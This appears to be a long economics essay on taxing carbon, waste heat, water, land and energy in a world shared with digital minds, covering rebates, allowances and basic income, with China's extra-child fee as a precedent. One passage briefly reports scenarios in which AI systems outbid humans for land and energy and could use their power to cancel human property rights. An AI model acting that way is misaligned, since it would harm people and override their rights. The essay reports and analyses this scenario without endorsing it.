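Carbon dioxide is the clearest case of harm that the market price leaves out. *The mortality cost of carbon* gives the standard theory that emissions reach their best level when their price equals the damage from one more tonne (the social cost of carbon). Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, put that damage at $185 a tonne. They ran a model of population, growth, climate and damage 10,000 times and added up four kinds of harm.

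| Kind of harm | Average damage per tonne |
|---|---|
| Deaths from changing temperatures | $90 |
| Losses in agriculture | $84 |
| Energy for heating and cooling buildings | $9 |
| Rising seas | $2 |

About 94% of the total is harm to human bodies or to the food supply. Digital minds would not die in heatwaves or need food. If a government counted only their welfare and kept the other two figures unchanged, the efficient tax would drop from $185 to $11. This is a rough inference, because the energy figure covers homes and offices, and a world with many data centres could have a much larger cooling bill. Rennert and colleagues also leave out harms such as conflict and lost species. Even so, a high carbon tax is hard to defend unless the government counts harm to people.

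The efficient tax depends on whose welfare the planner counts. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* defines the social cost as the change in the planner's objective from one more tonne, and that objective adds up the welfare of whoever the planner counts. If the planner leaves a group out, the tax omits the harm to that group. The first Trump administration did something similar with foreigners. It cut the official American figure to between $1 and $7 a ton by excluding damage abroad, according to *Costs of climate change far surpass government estimates, study says*. The Biden administration went back to $51.

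The estimated harm to humans could also shrink if their incomes fell, even if nobody decided to ignore it. Rennert and colleagues value a death at about $10 million in the United States and scale that figure in proportion to a country's income per person. If human incomes halved and nothing else changed, the $90 for deaths would become $45.

Estimates of the harm from a tonne of CO2 depend as much on how they weigh future harm as on whose harm they count. The discount rate is the percentage by which harm counts for less with each year of delay. Rennert and colleagues get $308 a tonne with a near-term rate of 1.5%, and $80 with 3%. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* gives values from $26 to $1,800 by varying the discount rate, the damage estimates and the path of future warming. The estimates vary so widely that a government could probably find a respectable one to support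 the carbon tax it wanted.

### Waste heat

A tax on all energy, clean or dirty, needs a different harm to justify it. The best candidate is waste heat, since nearly all the energy people use ends up warming their surroundings. Balbi and Lingam (2024) calculate in *Waste Heat and Habitability* that the world's primary energy use averages about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The extra greenhouse effect from human activity is 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

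The matching tax on heat would be small. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's figures imply that a tonne of carbon dioxide traps roughly 400,000 kilowatt-hours of heat over a century. If that heat does $185 of harm, one kilowatt-hour does about a twentieth of a cent. A person with an average share of world energy use would then owe around $10 a year for heat, compared with about $870 for 4.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The $185 discounts later harm and includes damage after the first century, so the true heat tax could easily be several times larger or smaller, but it would still be far too small to ruin anyone.

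A flat charge per kilowatt-hour would also be the wrong tax for this harm, because some energy sources add more heat than others. Fossil fuels and nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. A solar panel adds heat only by absorbing sunlight that the ground would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, it adds at most 30% as much heat as those sources do for the same power. Wind and hydroelectric power may add none directly. The human body also adds little, because the energy in food comes from sunlight that plants captured recently and that would mostly have warmed the ground anyway.

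Growth in energy use could strengthen the case for a tax on waste heat. Balbi and Lingam find that warming from waste heat rises roughly in proportion to energy use. If energy use grew at 2% a year, about the average of the industrial era, waste heat would match today's greenhouse effect in about 210 years. At 10%, which a digital economy might conceivably reach, it would take about 45. Their formula implies that using around 500 times as much energy as today would cause 6°C of warming, which they treat as a possible threshold for a global collapse of biodiversity. By then a heat tax would correct a real harm, though most of the victims would again be biological, since chips run at temperatures that would kill a person.

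*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) argues that better technology cannot get around the heat limit, which is true only if energy use keeps growing. A more efficient chip releases less heat for the same work, so a heat tax would give digital minds a reason to improve their hardware. Until total energy use is far higher, waste heat will do mostly local harm. Balbi and Lingam note that it already contributes to warming in large, dense cities. If digital minds crowd into a few of these cities, as Hanson expects, an efficient heat tax would be high there and close to zero in the countryside where people lived.

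### Water

Water needs a price more often than a tax. The English economist David Ricardo observed in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) that nobody pays for air or water while there is plenty for everyone. A price becomes useful when people want more water than there is.

Suppose a river can supply 100 million cubic metres a year, and farms, homes and data centres would take 150 million if it were free. A price of €0.50 per cubic metre brings demand down to 100 million, and the water goes to the users who value it most. If the state adds a tax of €0.20, the seller has to cut its price to €0.30 to sell the same amount. Users pay what they paid before, and the state collects €20 million that the seller used to keep. If the seller holds its price at €0.50, some of the water goes unused, with no benefit to anyone.

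If users had been getting the water for free, a charge of €0.50 would end the shortage, whether it was legally a price or a tax. A further tax makes sense only for harm that the price does not cover, for example when one farm's pumping dries up a neighbour's well or kills the fish downstream.

A tax on a person's whole water footprint would mostly miss these harms, because most of that footprint is rain that falls on fields and pastures. In practice, it would largely be a tax on farmland.

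### Land rent and land area

The efficiency case for taxing land depends on its fixed supply, not on harm. The American writer Henry George, whose *Progress and Poverty* was a nineteenth-century bestseller, wanted the state to take the full rental value of unimproved land and abolish every other tax. Schwartz notes in *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism* that economists from Milton Friedman to Joseph Stiglitz have endorsed George's land tax. In 2021, Sam Altman proposed paying for a universal dividend partly by taxing land values.

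Ricardo explains why landlords cannot pass such a tax on. Three farms use the same amount of labour and produce 180, 170 and 160 quarters of wheat (a quarter is an old measure of grain). The poorest farm earns no rent. A farmer will pay up to 20 quarters a year to have the best farm instead of the poorest, and up to 10 for the middle one. A tax on rent takes part of these rents, but it does not change how much more the better farms produce, so their landlords cannot charge more. The poorest farm owes no tax, and its costs set the price of wheat, so the price of bread stays the same.

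A charge per hectare works differently, because the poorest farm has to pay it too. In Ricardo's example, the state charges £100 on every farm. A farm that grows 1,000 quarters can stay in business only if wheat rises by 2 shillings (a tenth of a pound) a quarter. A better farm that grows 2,000 quarters then earns an extra £200 and pays £100 in tax. The two farms' customers pay £300 more in total, and the treasury gets £200 of it. The better farm keeps the other £100 until its lease comes up for renewal, when it goes to the landlord.

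In a society shared with digital minds, only humans would buy wheat, so a charge per hectare of farmland could fall on them as a tax on food. It would also enrich the owners of the best fields. This is Ricardo's result, and it requires some farmland to earn no rent. If operators of servers or solar farms were bidding for every field, even the worst field would earn rent. A charge on all land, whatever its use, would then reduce landowners' income without changing food prices, as long as it was smaller than the rent on the worst field.

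Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on fixed resources to become more valuable as AI reduces the role of human labour. To the traditional example of land, they add radio spectrum, satellite orbits and deposits of rare earths. They warn that some resources only look fixed, since the supply is not truly fixed if a high tax discourages people from searching for new deposits. In their model, efficiency does not limit the tax on a truly fixed resource. If the government cannot tax consumption heavily enough, it should raise the tax on the fixed resource until owning more of it is no longer associated with being better off.

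A land value tax distorts nothing because the owner can do nothing to avoid it. This makes it the hardest of these taxes to oppose on efficiency grounds, but also the one that can take wealth most completely. At a rate of 100%, owners would keep their titles, but the bare land would have no sale value.

### When people cannot use less

Harm to others can justify taxing even a bodily need, because the Pigouvian rule bases the tax on the harm and not on how buyers respond. But if buyers hardly respond, the tax mostly just moves money. In an invented example, a person uses 1,000 units of energy at €1 each, and each unit does €0.20 of harm. If a €0.20 tax raises the price by 20% but reduces use by only 1%, to 990 units, it prevents €2 of harm and costs the person about €1 in lost benefit. The net gain is about €1, while the treasury collects €198.

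The same numbers would make the tax attractive to someone who wanted revenue, since it raises €198 and causes a loss of only €1. In 1927 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey showed that a government that needs to raise a fixed sum does the least damage by putting its highest rates on the goods whose sales respond least to price. Rich countries have mostly ignored this advice, but Korinek and Lockwood think it could become relevant again if taxes on labour decline. They have in mind goods that are hard to tax and chores that people do at home, and they do not propose taxing subsistence. On its own, Ramsey's rule would imply taxing it heavily, because few things respond less to price than the need to eat. But the rule ignores distribution, so it counts a euro taken from someone who will go hungry the same as a euro taken from anyone else.

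Workers once had some protection against taxes on food. Ricardo argued that a tax on necessities raises wages and so cuts into profits, because employers have to pay workers enough to live on. If machines do the work, employers no longer have that reason to raise wages, and people have to pay the whole tax themselves.

Over a longer period, bodily needs can fall, but mainly through fewer or smaller bodies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) discuss what could happen if basic resources became too expensive for people. Many might decide they could not afford children, and the population would shrink without anyone starving. They also mention more dystopian suggestions, such as drugs that reduce how much energy people need from food, and uploading people into a simulated world that uses less energy. A tax on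 bodily use could reduce it by a large amount only by pushing people towards choices like these.

### Taxing people or outbidding them

In Korinek and Stiglitz's account, markets could make human workers poorer even without a tax. They model output as *F*(*K*, *H* + *M*), where *K* is capital, *H* is human labour and *M* is machine labour that can perfectly replace human labour. Adding a machine lowers human wages, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. In the long run, machines can build more machines and more capital, so neither stays scarce. Land and other resources that nobody can produce eventually limit growth. Human wages then fall in real terms, while the owners of the scarce resources collect all the rents. Because a tax on those rents distorts nothing, a government could use the money to compensate workers and leave everybody better off.

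Their section on "the return of Malthus" goes further and covers AI systems that own resources and act for themselves. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow until food runs short. In the section's scenario, people at first gain from trade with the AI systems, which are productive and mostly want things like silicon. Later the systems multiply, compete for land and energy, and push up prices until people can no longer afford either.

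Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes a similar argument with a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A* *L*^*a* *K*^*b* *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1

Here *A* is technology, *L* is labour by humans and AI, *K* is capital and *W* is land. If labour and capital both double while land and technology stay the same, wages are multiplied by 2^(−*c*). If *c* is 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, each doubling cuts wages by about 7%. After ten doublings, wages have halved and the rent on land is 512 times its original level.

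Barnett expects new technology to hold wages up, perhaps for many years, but not forever, because innovation must eventually reach physical limits. Wages could then fall to the cost of the energy an AI worker needs, which may be less than a human needs to live on. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below human subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These are personal judgements that the formula cannot produce. Barnett also points out that low wages need not mean poverty, since people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity.

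They could also live on rent. In the example, someone with no land loses half their income, but someone who owns a field gets 512 times as much for it. Rising prices transfer wealth to whoever owns the scarce resource, and humans currently own all of it. A tax on rent moves that gain to the state. Suppose servers push the rent on a house plot from €1,000 to €10,000 a year.

| | Before the servers | After, with no tax | After, with an 80% tax on rent |
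|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant pays the landlord | €1,000 | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Owner who lives on the plot pays the state | €0 | €0 | €8,000 |
| Landlord keeps | €1,000 | €10,000 | €2,000 |

The servers outbid the tenant with or without the tax. The owner who lives on the plot can ignore the servers' offer if there is no tax, but has to find €8,000 a year or leave if there is one. If the state gave the tax revenue to people without land, the tenant would be better off than without the tax. If it spent the money on someone else, the tax would remove the owner's protection without helping the tenant.

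That protection is central to Korinek and Stiglitz's remedy. They suggest barring people from selling their scarce resources to AI systems, which would create a kind of human "reservation". For energy, which people use up, they suggest permanent rights to a certain amount, or an income that rises with prices. They add in a note that this assumes AI systems do not use their power to cancel the property rights. A land value tax would leave those rights formally intact but could still force people off the reservation, because they would owe more whenever AI systems bid up the price of land and would not be allowed to sell to them.

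When people who occupy land make it more expensive, sellers gain what buyers lose, so there is no net harm for a Pigouvian tax to correct, though a digital majority might argue that the higher price harms others. Korinek and Stiglitz do see a kind of inefficiency in such price changes, because people could not buy insurance against AI before knowing whether they would gain or lose from it. If everyone could have, the winners would now be paying the losers. In this scenario, the losers are people who have only their labour to sell, so the argument supports paying them rather than taxing them.

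### Whose welfare counts?

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026) revises the first welfare theorem, which holds that competitive markets are efficient under ideal conditions. Under the revised theorem, economists must specify which systems' welfare counts before they can call an outcome efficient. Those who model taxes on AI usually count only humans.

Korinek and Lockwood do so openly. In their model of an economy dominated by AI, an AI entity owns all the capital and has no weight in social welfare. Each year it spends part of its output on its own goals, pays a share *τ* of the rest as tax, and reinvests what remains. People live on the tax. Their consumption in year *t* is proportional to *τ*(1 − *τ*)^*t*, so a higher rate gives them more at first but slows the growth of the capital they depend on. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree. If each doubling of consumption is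 worth the same to people, and welfare a year from now counts *β* times as much as welfare today, the best rate is

*τ* = 1 − *β*

With *β* at 0.96, that is 4% of the AI entity's capital a year. The entity's goals do not affect the rate. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, the rate rises to about 11% in one of Korinek and Lockwood's examples, because fast growth will give people plenty to consume later.

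Other models, which also count human welfare, support curbs on AI for different reasons. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) finds that private investors build too much AI because each ignores the effect of everyone's investment on shared risks, prices and incentives. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the best policy taxes AI capital and subsidises ordinary capital.

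None of these papers considers the reverse case, in which people own the capital and the state counts only the welfare of digital minds, but Korinek and Lockwood's model is easy to adapt to it. The results here are inferred from their model and are not their own. The formula is the same, except that *β* now describes how patient the digital minds are. If they are as patient as people, the state takes 4% of human wealth a year. Someone who earns 8% on their capital and spends 3% of it each year would still get slightly richer. Someone who spends the same share but earns only 4% would lose about 3% of their wealth each year, and half of it in roughly 22 years.

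The rate is that moderate only because, in the model, the state can tax capital but not seize it. A state that placed no value on human welfare would count people's spending on themselves as a loss. If it could transfer their capital to digital owners who would invest it equally well, it would have no reason to delay the transfer. The rate also assumes that digital minds experience time as people do. Minds that ran a thousand times faster and discounted by experienced time would count next year's welfare as worth almost nothing today, and the formula would give a tax of nearly 100%. Land doesn't need reinvestment to keep existing, so the best tax on it would be close to 100% of the rent, however patient the digital minds were.

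Reversing the weights has the opposite effect on carbon. Most of the harm is no longer counted, so the efficient tax falls from $185 a tonne to perhaps $11. A state that ignored human welfare but still charged people $185 could defend that rate only as a way of raising money.

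## How much would humans pay, and could rebates or exemptions protect them?

Suppose, for illustration, that 8 billion humans share the world with 8 trillion digital minds. Each human accounts for 2,500 watts, the current average. Each digital mind accounts for 25 watts, less than a tenth of what one would probably need on current hardware. The state taxes all energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Businesses pass the whole tax on in their prices, and nobody uses less energy in response.

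The average human uses a steady 2,500 watts, or 21,900 kilowatt-hours a year, and so pays $1,095. A digital mind uses 219 kilowatt-hours and pays $10.95. Digital minds still pay $87.6 trillion of the $96.4 trillion raised, or 91%, because there are so many of them.

The average person would pay $3 a day, which is also the World Bank's line for extreme poverty. People living on that amount use much less energy than average, but even a quarter of the average bill would take a quarter of their income. The 5-cent rate is also about a hundred times what the harm from waste heat would justify, so a state that charged it on clean energy would be doing so for the revenue.

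### An equal dividend

The state could pay all the revenue back as a dividend, in equal amounts to every mind. Each recipient's net burden is then

net burden = *t* × (*q* − *a*)

where *t* is the tax per unit, *q* is the recipient's own use, and *a* is total taxed use divided by the number of recipients. In the example *a* is about 241 kilowatt-hours, so the dividend is $12. Each human loses about $1,083 a year and each digital mind gains $1.08. The state could truthfully announce that it had returned every cent.

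It might seem that this result depends on there being trillions of digital minds. It mostly doesn't. If there are *n* digital minds for each human, and a human uses *h* units a year and a digital mind *d*, the formula becomes

each human's net burden = *t* × (*h* − *d*) × *n* / (*n* + 1)

The last factor is 0.5 when *n* is 1, about 0.91 when *n* is 10, and very close to 1 when *n* is 1,000.

| Digital minds per human | Power per digital mind | Each human, per year |
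|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 watts | loses $1,083 |
| 10 | 25 watts | loses $986 |
| 1 | 25 watts | loses $542 |
| 1 | 280 watts | loses $486 |
| 1 | 10,000 watts | gains about $1,640 |

Humans would lose nearly as much with ten low-resource digital minds per person as with a thousand. Even with one per person, roughly Shiller's central estimate for 2050, they would lose half as much as in the main example.

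In the last row, 8 billion digital minds use 10,000 watts each, perhaps because they think much faster than people. Average use is 6,250 watts, the dividend is about $2,740, and the average human receives more than they pay in tax. An American who uses 10,000 watts would still lose about $1,640. This world uses less than half as much energy in total as the world in the first row, yet its humans do far better, because whether the average human gains or loses depends only on whether they use less or more energy than the average digital mind.

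### Living on savings

People without wages have to pay the tax out of their capital or what it earns. The table shows how long $400,000 would last a retired person who earns 4% a year on it after inflation and spends $15,000 a year plus the tax. Without the tax, the money would never run out.

| Tax per kilowatt-hour | Yearly bill | Savings last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1,095 | about 130 years |
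| 10 cents | $2,190 | about 68 years |
| 20 cents | $4,380 | about 45 years |
| 50 cents | $10,950 | about 24 years |

These figures leave out the equal dividend, which is too small to change them much. At 5 cents, the retired person will die long before the money runs out. At 50 cents, someone who retires at 65 will run out of money at 89.

Korinek and Lockwood prove a more general result about taxes and savings. Over a lifetime, a household can spend its initial wealth plus whatever it earns and receives, with future sums discounted at the market rate of interest. If the state adds a tax at rate *T* to the price of everything the household buys, then

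(1 + *T*) × lifetime consumption = initial wealth + lifetime earnings and transfers

Dividing both sides by 1 + *T* shows that the household can consume exactly as much as if the state had taken a share *T*/(1 + *T*) of its initial wealth and income and left its spending untaxed. That share is a fifth for a consumption tax of 25% and two thirds for a tax of 200%. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%, which is equivalent to a share of 27%.

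Saving the money does not help, because the tax will still apply when the saver spends it. A retired person has no future wages, so nearly all of the loss comes out of savings. Korinek and Lockwood note that an unexpected rise in the tax is an implicit levy on wealth that people already hold. They do not recommend an explicit levy on that wealth, partly because people could object that it is expropriation.

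Each further rise in the tax takes a share of what is left, so no finite rate takes everything. Going from 25% to 50%, for example, takes a sixth of what remained at 25%. But in Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, as the consumption tax keeps rising, differences in wealth disappear and everyone ends up living on the same transfer from the state. They count this as the ideal outcome, since all the recipients in their model are human. If trillions of digital minds drew the same transfer, humans would end up living on the amount paid to each digital mind.

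The equivalence holds when the tax rate stays constant, the tax covers all consumption, and capital income is not taxed. Households must also be able to move money freely between years, and the state must adjust its transfers and savings to match. A tax on energy alone departs from these conditions in important ways.

A tax on subsistence use takes the same amount from everyone, while a consumption tax takes the same fraction of everyone's wealth. To pay $1,095 a year forever at 4% interest, a person has to set aside $27,375. That is about 7% of the retired person's $400,000, 0.3% of a $10 million fortune, and all the savings of someone who has $27,375. Rich people use more energy than poor people, so the real pattern would be less extreme, but the part of the tax that falls on bodily needs works this way. People can avoid some of the rest by buying things that take less energy to make, but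 they could not avoid a uniform consumption tax that way.

An energy tax is less dangerous than a consumption tax in one respect, because it reaches digital minds that a consumption tax might miss. Korinek and Lockwood want governments to tax AI services that people buy for themselves and to exempt those that businesses use in production. In their model of an economy run by AI, the AI's spending on its own goals escapes the consumption tax entirely. A legislature would have to decide whether the electricity that runs a digital mind is a business input or the equivalent of food. If it decided the electricity was a business input, a general consumption tax could fall on humans alone, even where digital minds used 91% of the energy.

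### Who holds the right to use energy?

An efficient price does not determine who should receive the money. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, showed this with a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbour's crops, where a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, keeping the third steer costs $3 in compensation. Otherwise, the farmer will offer the rancher up to $3 to keep only two, so keeping the third means giving up that $3. The rancher faces the same cost and keeps the same number of cattle either way, so the law changes only how money is distributed between the rancher and the farmer.

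Coase assumed that bargaining costs nothing, which he called "a very unrealistic assumption". Billions of humans and trillions of digital minds could hardly negotiate over every power line. A government can avoid most of the bargaining by issuing a fixed number of tradable permits. Montgomery (1972), in *Markets in licenses and efficient pollution control programs*, extended Coase's result to such markets. Under the right conditions, permits end up with whoever values them most, whether the government auctions them or gives them away, but that choice still determines who gets the money the permits are worth.

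There is decent evidence that this works for companies. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, studied power producers in the European Union's carbon market before and after a change in the rules for free permits. Producers that lost free permits bought more permits, and their emissions did not depend on how many they had received free. Small emitters were a possible exception, perhaps because trading was too much trouble for them. *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-and-trade" (Zaklan 2023)* (2024) supported the overall finding but mostly did not find the exception. It also reported that defining the affected companies differently reversed the sign of most estimates, which is a reason for some caution about the result.

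Unlike humans, though, power companies do not need food. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a logically valid version of Coase's theorem in two parts. If the parties are rational and can bargain freely, the outcome is efficient whoever holds the rights. For the outcome also to be the same whoever holds them, the value people place on things must not be limited by how much money they have, and their preferences must satisfy a technical condition.

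The condition about money fails for anyone near subsistence. Suppose a person with $2,000 needs the last available block of energy to survive the winter, and a digital firm would pay $5,000 for it. If the person owns the block, they will refuse any offer, because they would die without the energy and couldn't use the money. If the firm owns it, the person can offer only $2,000, and the firm will refuse. Neither case allows a trade that both sides want, so both outcomes are efficient, even though the person freezes to death in the second.

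### Paying the money to humans

The state can therefore protect humans without making the tax less efficient, as long as the money it gives them doesn't depend on how much energy they use. Someone who uses one less kilowatt-hour then still saves 5 cents. The table shows the effects of different splits of the revenue in the main example.

| Where the revenue goes | Each human, per year | Each digital mind, per year |
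|---|---|---|
| Neither group | −$1,095 | −$10.95 |
| Equal dividend to every mind | −$1,083 | +$1.08 |
| 9.1% to humans, the rest to digital minds | $0 | $0 |
| 10% to humans, the rest to digital minds | +$110 | −$0.11 |
| All to humans | +$10,950 | −$10.95 |

Protecting the average human takes only the 9.1% of revenue that humans paid in, and costs each digital mind the $1.08 a year it would have gained from an equal dividend. If the state paid all the revenue to humans, each of them would collect the tax of a thousand digital minds, and a higher rate would make them richer. The worry about footprint taxes would then be about digital minds that could barely afford their electricity.

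The 10% row follows a suggestion by Bostrom and Shulman, who think there is a plausible case that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all natural resources and wealth, such as 10%, broadly distributed. Ten percent of the tax revenue would slightly more than cover the average bill. A fixed share also has the advantage that copying digital minds cannot dilute it. An earlier paper by Shulman and Bostrom describes a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of resources, which they expect to be ample because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. In the example, however, 0.01% of the revenue is only $1.20 per human.

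All of these dividends protect the average human, but they can leave people who use much more energy than average worse off. If the state refunds $1,095 to each human, someone who uses 500 watts gains $876 and someone who uses 10,000 watts loses $3,285. Some heavy users own large houses and fly a lot, while others live somewhere very cold or depend on medical equipment.

### Free allowances and untaxed blocks

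Instead of money, the state could give each human a tax-free allowance of 21,900 kilowatt-hours, which they could use or sell. At the 5-cent rate, this is worth as much as a $1,095 dividend. Someone who cut their use to 2,000 watts could sell the spare 4,380 kilowatt-hours for $219.

A fixed dividend and an energy allowance differ when the tax goes up. At 50 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average human owes $10,950, so a dividend fixed at $1,095 leaves $9,855 uncovered. The allowance is still enough because it is set in energy rather than money. A human who held such an allowance for life would have little to fear from repeated tax increases, as long as the law that created it lasted.

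If people can sell their allowances, those in debt could sell years of future allowances and then have to buy energy at the taxed price. The state could let people sell only what they have left at the end of each year, but that would stop some people from raising money for things they need more than energy.

Governments more often make the first block of use cheap for everybody. According to CPUC's *Medical Baseline*, a page from California's utilities regulator, every home gets a "Baseline Allowance" of gas and electricity at the utility's lowest residential rate, with the amount set by season and climate zone. A bill on LegiScan describes this allowance as the lowest block in a schedule where the price per unit rises with use.

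In a society shared with digital minds, the size of the tax-free block would largely determine who pays the tax and how much it raises. Suppose the law leaves the first 219 kilowatt-hours untaxed for every mind. That covers everything a digital mind uses, so digital minds pay nothing, while each human still owes $1,084. The human share of the tax rises from 9% to 100%. If the law instead leaves the first 21,900 kilowatt-hours untaxed for every mind, nobody owes anything and the tax raises no money. To protect humans and still raise revenue, the law would have to give humans a larger block than digital minds.

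Untaxed blocks on household meters would also leave most of a person's energy footprint taxed. Generating the average American's home electricity takes about 11,100 kilowatt-hours of fuel a year, and the tax on that fuel is $555. The tax on the full American footprint of 10,000 watts is $4,380 a year. Exempting all home electricity would remove about 13% of the bill, and people would pay the rest through the prices of food, steel and transport. A dividend or a saleable allowance can cover those costs as well.

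### Relief for bodies that need more

Some existing schemes base allowances on a person's physical needs. California's Medical Baseline gives extra low-priced energy to people who rely on life support or have certain conditions, such as multiple sclerosis or a compromised immune system. Under the bill text on LegiScan, a doctor can certify that extra heating or cooling is medically necessary to keep a patient alive or stop their condition from getting worse. Southern California Edison's *Medical Baseline Allowance* puts the extra amount at 16.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, which patients still pay for, but at the lowest rate. That averages about 690 watts, nearly seven times the power a human body uses, and the tax on it in the example would be about $300 a year.

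England has a similar scheme for water, WaterSure, which caps bills at the average for the water company's area instead of cutting the unit price. According to *Proposed reforms to the WaterSure support scheme*, from the environment ministry (Defra), it covers households that receive means-tested benefits and need a lot of water because of a medical condition or because three or more children live at home. They must also have a water meter, be waiting for one, or be unable to have one. The scheme saves 260,000 households an average of £325 a year, over a third of their typical bill, according to the UK Government's *Reduced bills for around 300,000 households in WaterSure reform*.

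In the example, the average tax bill per mind is only $12, because nearly all minds are digital. An equal dividend of $12 would barely reduce a human's bill, but a *cap* of $12 would remove almost all of it. Each digital mind would have to pay $1.08 more to make up the lost revenue. That is not an outlandish sum. Money Wellness reports that other water customers will pay an extra £1.14 on their bills to fund the latest WaterSure reform. But a human at the cap pays nothing for extra energy, and so has no reason to save any.

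Relief of this kind protects people from hardship, but a tax could exhaust their savings even if the relief worked as designed. To qualify for WaterSure, a household must now receive a means-tested benefit, and the main one in Britain, Universal Credit, is closed to anyone with savings above £16,000. Under that rule, the retired person with $400,000 would get no help until they had spent nearly all of it.

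The rules can also take a long time to catch up with need. In March 2026 the government announced what a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2026) calls the first significant update to WaterSure since 1999. The scheme will extend to households on disability benefits that are not means-tested, which should bring in another 53,000. Contact's *Reduced water bills for disabled households announced* adds that a new way of setting the cap will save most existing claimants up to £100, and that the changes take effect in early 2027. In an economy that changed as fast as software does, humans who depended on such a scheme could wait a very long time for an adjustment.

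### A basic income shared with copies

A universal basic income would avoid the means test. But Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds can copy themselves quickly and have as strong a claim to the income as humans, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to live, towards what a digital mind needs.

Suppose the state in the example promises $1,095 a year to every mind. A digital mind uses 219 kilowatt-hours a year, which cost about $33 at 10 cents each plus the tax. Hardware aside, anyone who controls a copy and its income can make more than $1,000 a year from it, and so has an incentive to create more. With 8 trillion digital minds, the promise would cost about $8.8 quadrillion a year, some 90 times what the tax raises. The state would have to cut the payment until it was no longer worthwhile to make copies to collect it.

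Humans would do worse if payments were instead based on how much each recipient benefits. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the money would then go to minds with low living costs, since a sum that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

They suggest several limits on copying by asking what laws people would want if humans could have a baby every few minutes. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet a child's needs, or obtain a permit under a quota. In the example, a bond of about $820, earning 4% interest, would cover a copy's $33 a year. The bond would keep the copy from destitution, but the copy would still reduce everyone else's share of a universal payment unless the law also removed its claim to a share.

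How much a quota helps depends on where the money comes from. Suppose the basic income comes from $20 trillion of land rent. If 8 billion humans are the only recipients, each gets $2,500. If a quota allows one digital mind per human, each recipient gets $1,250, and with a thousand per human, each gets $2.50. A quota helps much less if the income is a dividend from the energy tax, because even one 25-watt mind per human leaves each human $542 a year worse off. It also matters when the quota starts, because a quota on new copies does nothing about those that already exist. Bostrom and Shulman expect that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, not just eventually.

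For elections, Shulman and Bostrom propose that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. The same rule would work for dividends, though they don't propose that. If the 8 trillion digital minds were copies of 8 million originals, and each original shared one dividend with all its copies, each human and each family of copies would receive about $12,030 from the energy tax. Humans would gain nearly as much as if they received all the revenue, even though the law wouldn't mention them. But the state would need a way to tell a copy from a new mind, and anyone could try to claim another dividend by altering a copy slightly.

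## Whom have resource taxes targeted so far?

For about four decades, China charged parents for having a child outside the official birth quota. Officials defended the charge partly as compensation for what the child would use, so it is the closest large precedent for a tax on the resources a human body uses. Denmark plans to tax the emissions of its cows and pigs, and a few writers have proposed charging for babies or for heavy air passengers. Since 2025, American lawmakers and regulators have been looking for ways to raise charges on data centres rather than on people.

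### China's fee on extra children

ChinaFile's *Follow the Money* traces China's charge for extra births from an "extra birth fine" in the 1980s to an "unplanned birth fee" in 1994 and a "social support fee" in 2000. English-language sources often call it the social maintenance fee. In August 2002, shortly before new rules took effect, the Los Angeles Times' *China Redefines Extra Offspring as Burden Rather Than Offense* described the new name as a shift from individual fault to collective cost. According to Shine's *Experts question basis for 'social fostering fee'*, China's family planning commission also insisted that the fee was compensation for the extra public resources a child uses, not a fine.

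"Public resources" could just mean schools and hospitals, but the environment was also an official reason for the fee, though a very general one. Article 1 of the *Measures for Administration of Collection of Social Maintenance Fees* (2002), issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, lists "coordinated development" between population and the economy, society, resources and environment among several purposes. ChinaFile reports that the State Council defined the fee that year as a way to pay for public goods, adjust the consumption of natural resources and protect the environment, but the regulation does not contain this definition.

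China's social maintenance fee for extra children did not depend on resource use, so it was not a Pigouvian tax, even though the preamble mentioned resources. Under Article 3, officials started from average local income, then took account of the parents' own income and the circumstances of the birth. Each province chose what multiple of income to charge. In provinces such as Hubei, Henan and Sichuan it was at most 3 for one extra child, according to Zhang (2016). In Beijing it ranged from 3 to 10, as Li reported in *《北京市社会抚养费征收管理办法》修改稿开始征求意见*, and parents who earned more than the local average paid the multiple on their own income. A rich family that lived frugally could therefore owe far more than a poor one that burned coal all winter.

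Parents had 30 days to pay the full fee. China's State Council let those in hardship apply to pay in instalments, but did not waive the fee for those who could not pay at all. Late payers owed an extra 0.2% a month, and officials could ask a court to collect the debt. The Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *China*, a research report for asylum cases, cites documents reporting fees of about 12,000 to 110,000 yuan (C$2,300 to C$20,600). One couple in Shandong owed 64,626 yuan for a third child born in 2017. When they missed the deadline, the authorities froze their bank account, which held 22,957 yuan. Forced abortions and sterilisations, the harsher part of the system, continued alongside the fee.

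The fee was meant to discourage births, but its revenue gave local officials a reason to keep it. Seventeen provinces told a lawyer, Youshui Wu, that they had collected a total of 16.5 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion) in 2012. None explained how it had spent the money. According to ChinaFile, poorer provinces relied on the fee more than richer ones, and some officials tolerated extra births because their own incomes depended on the resulting fees.

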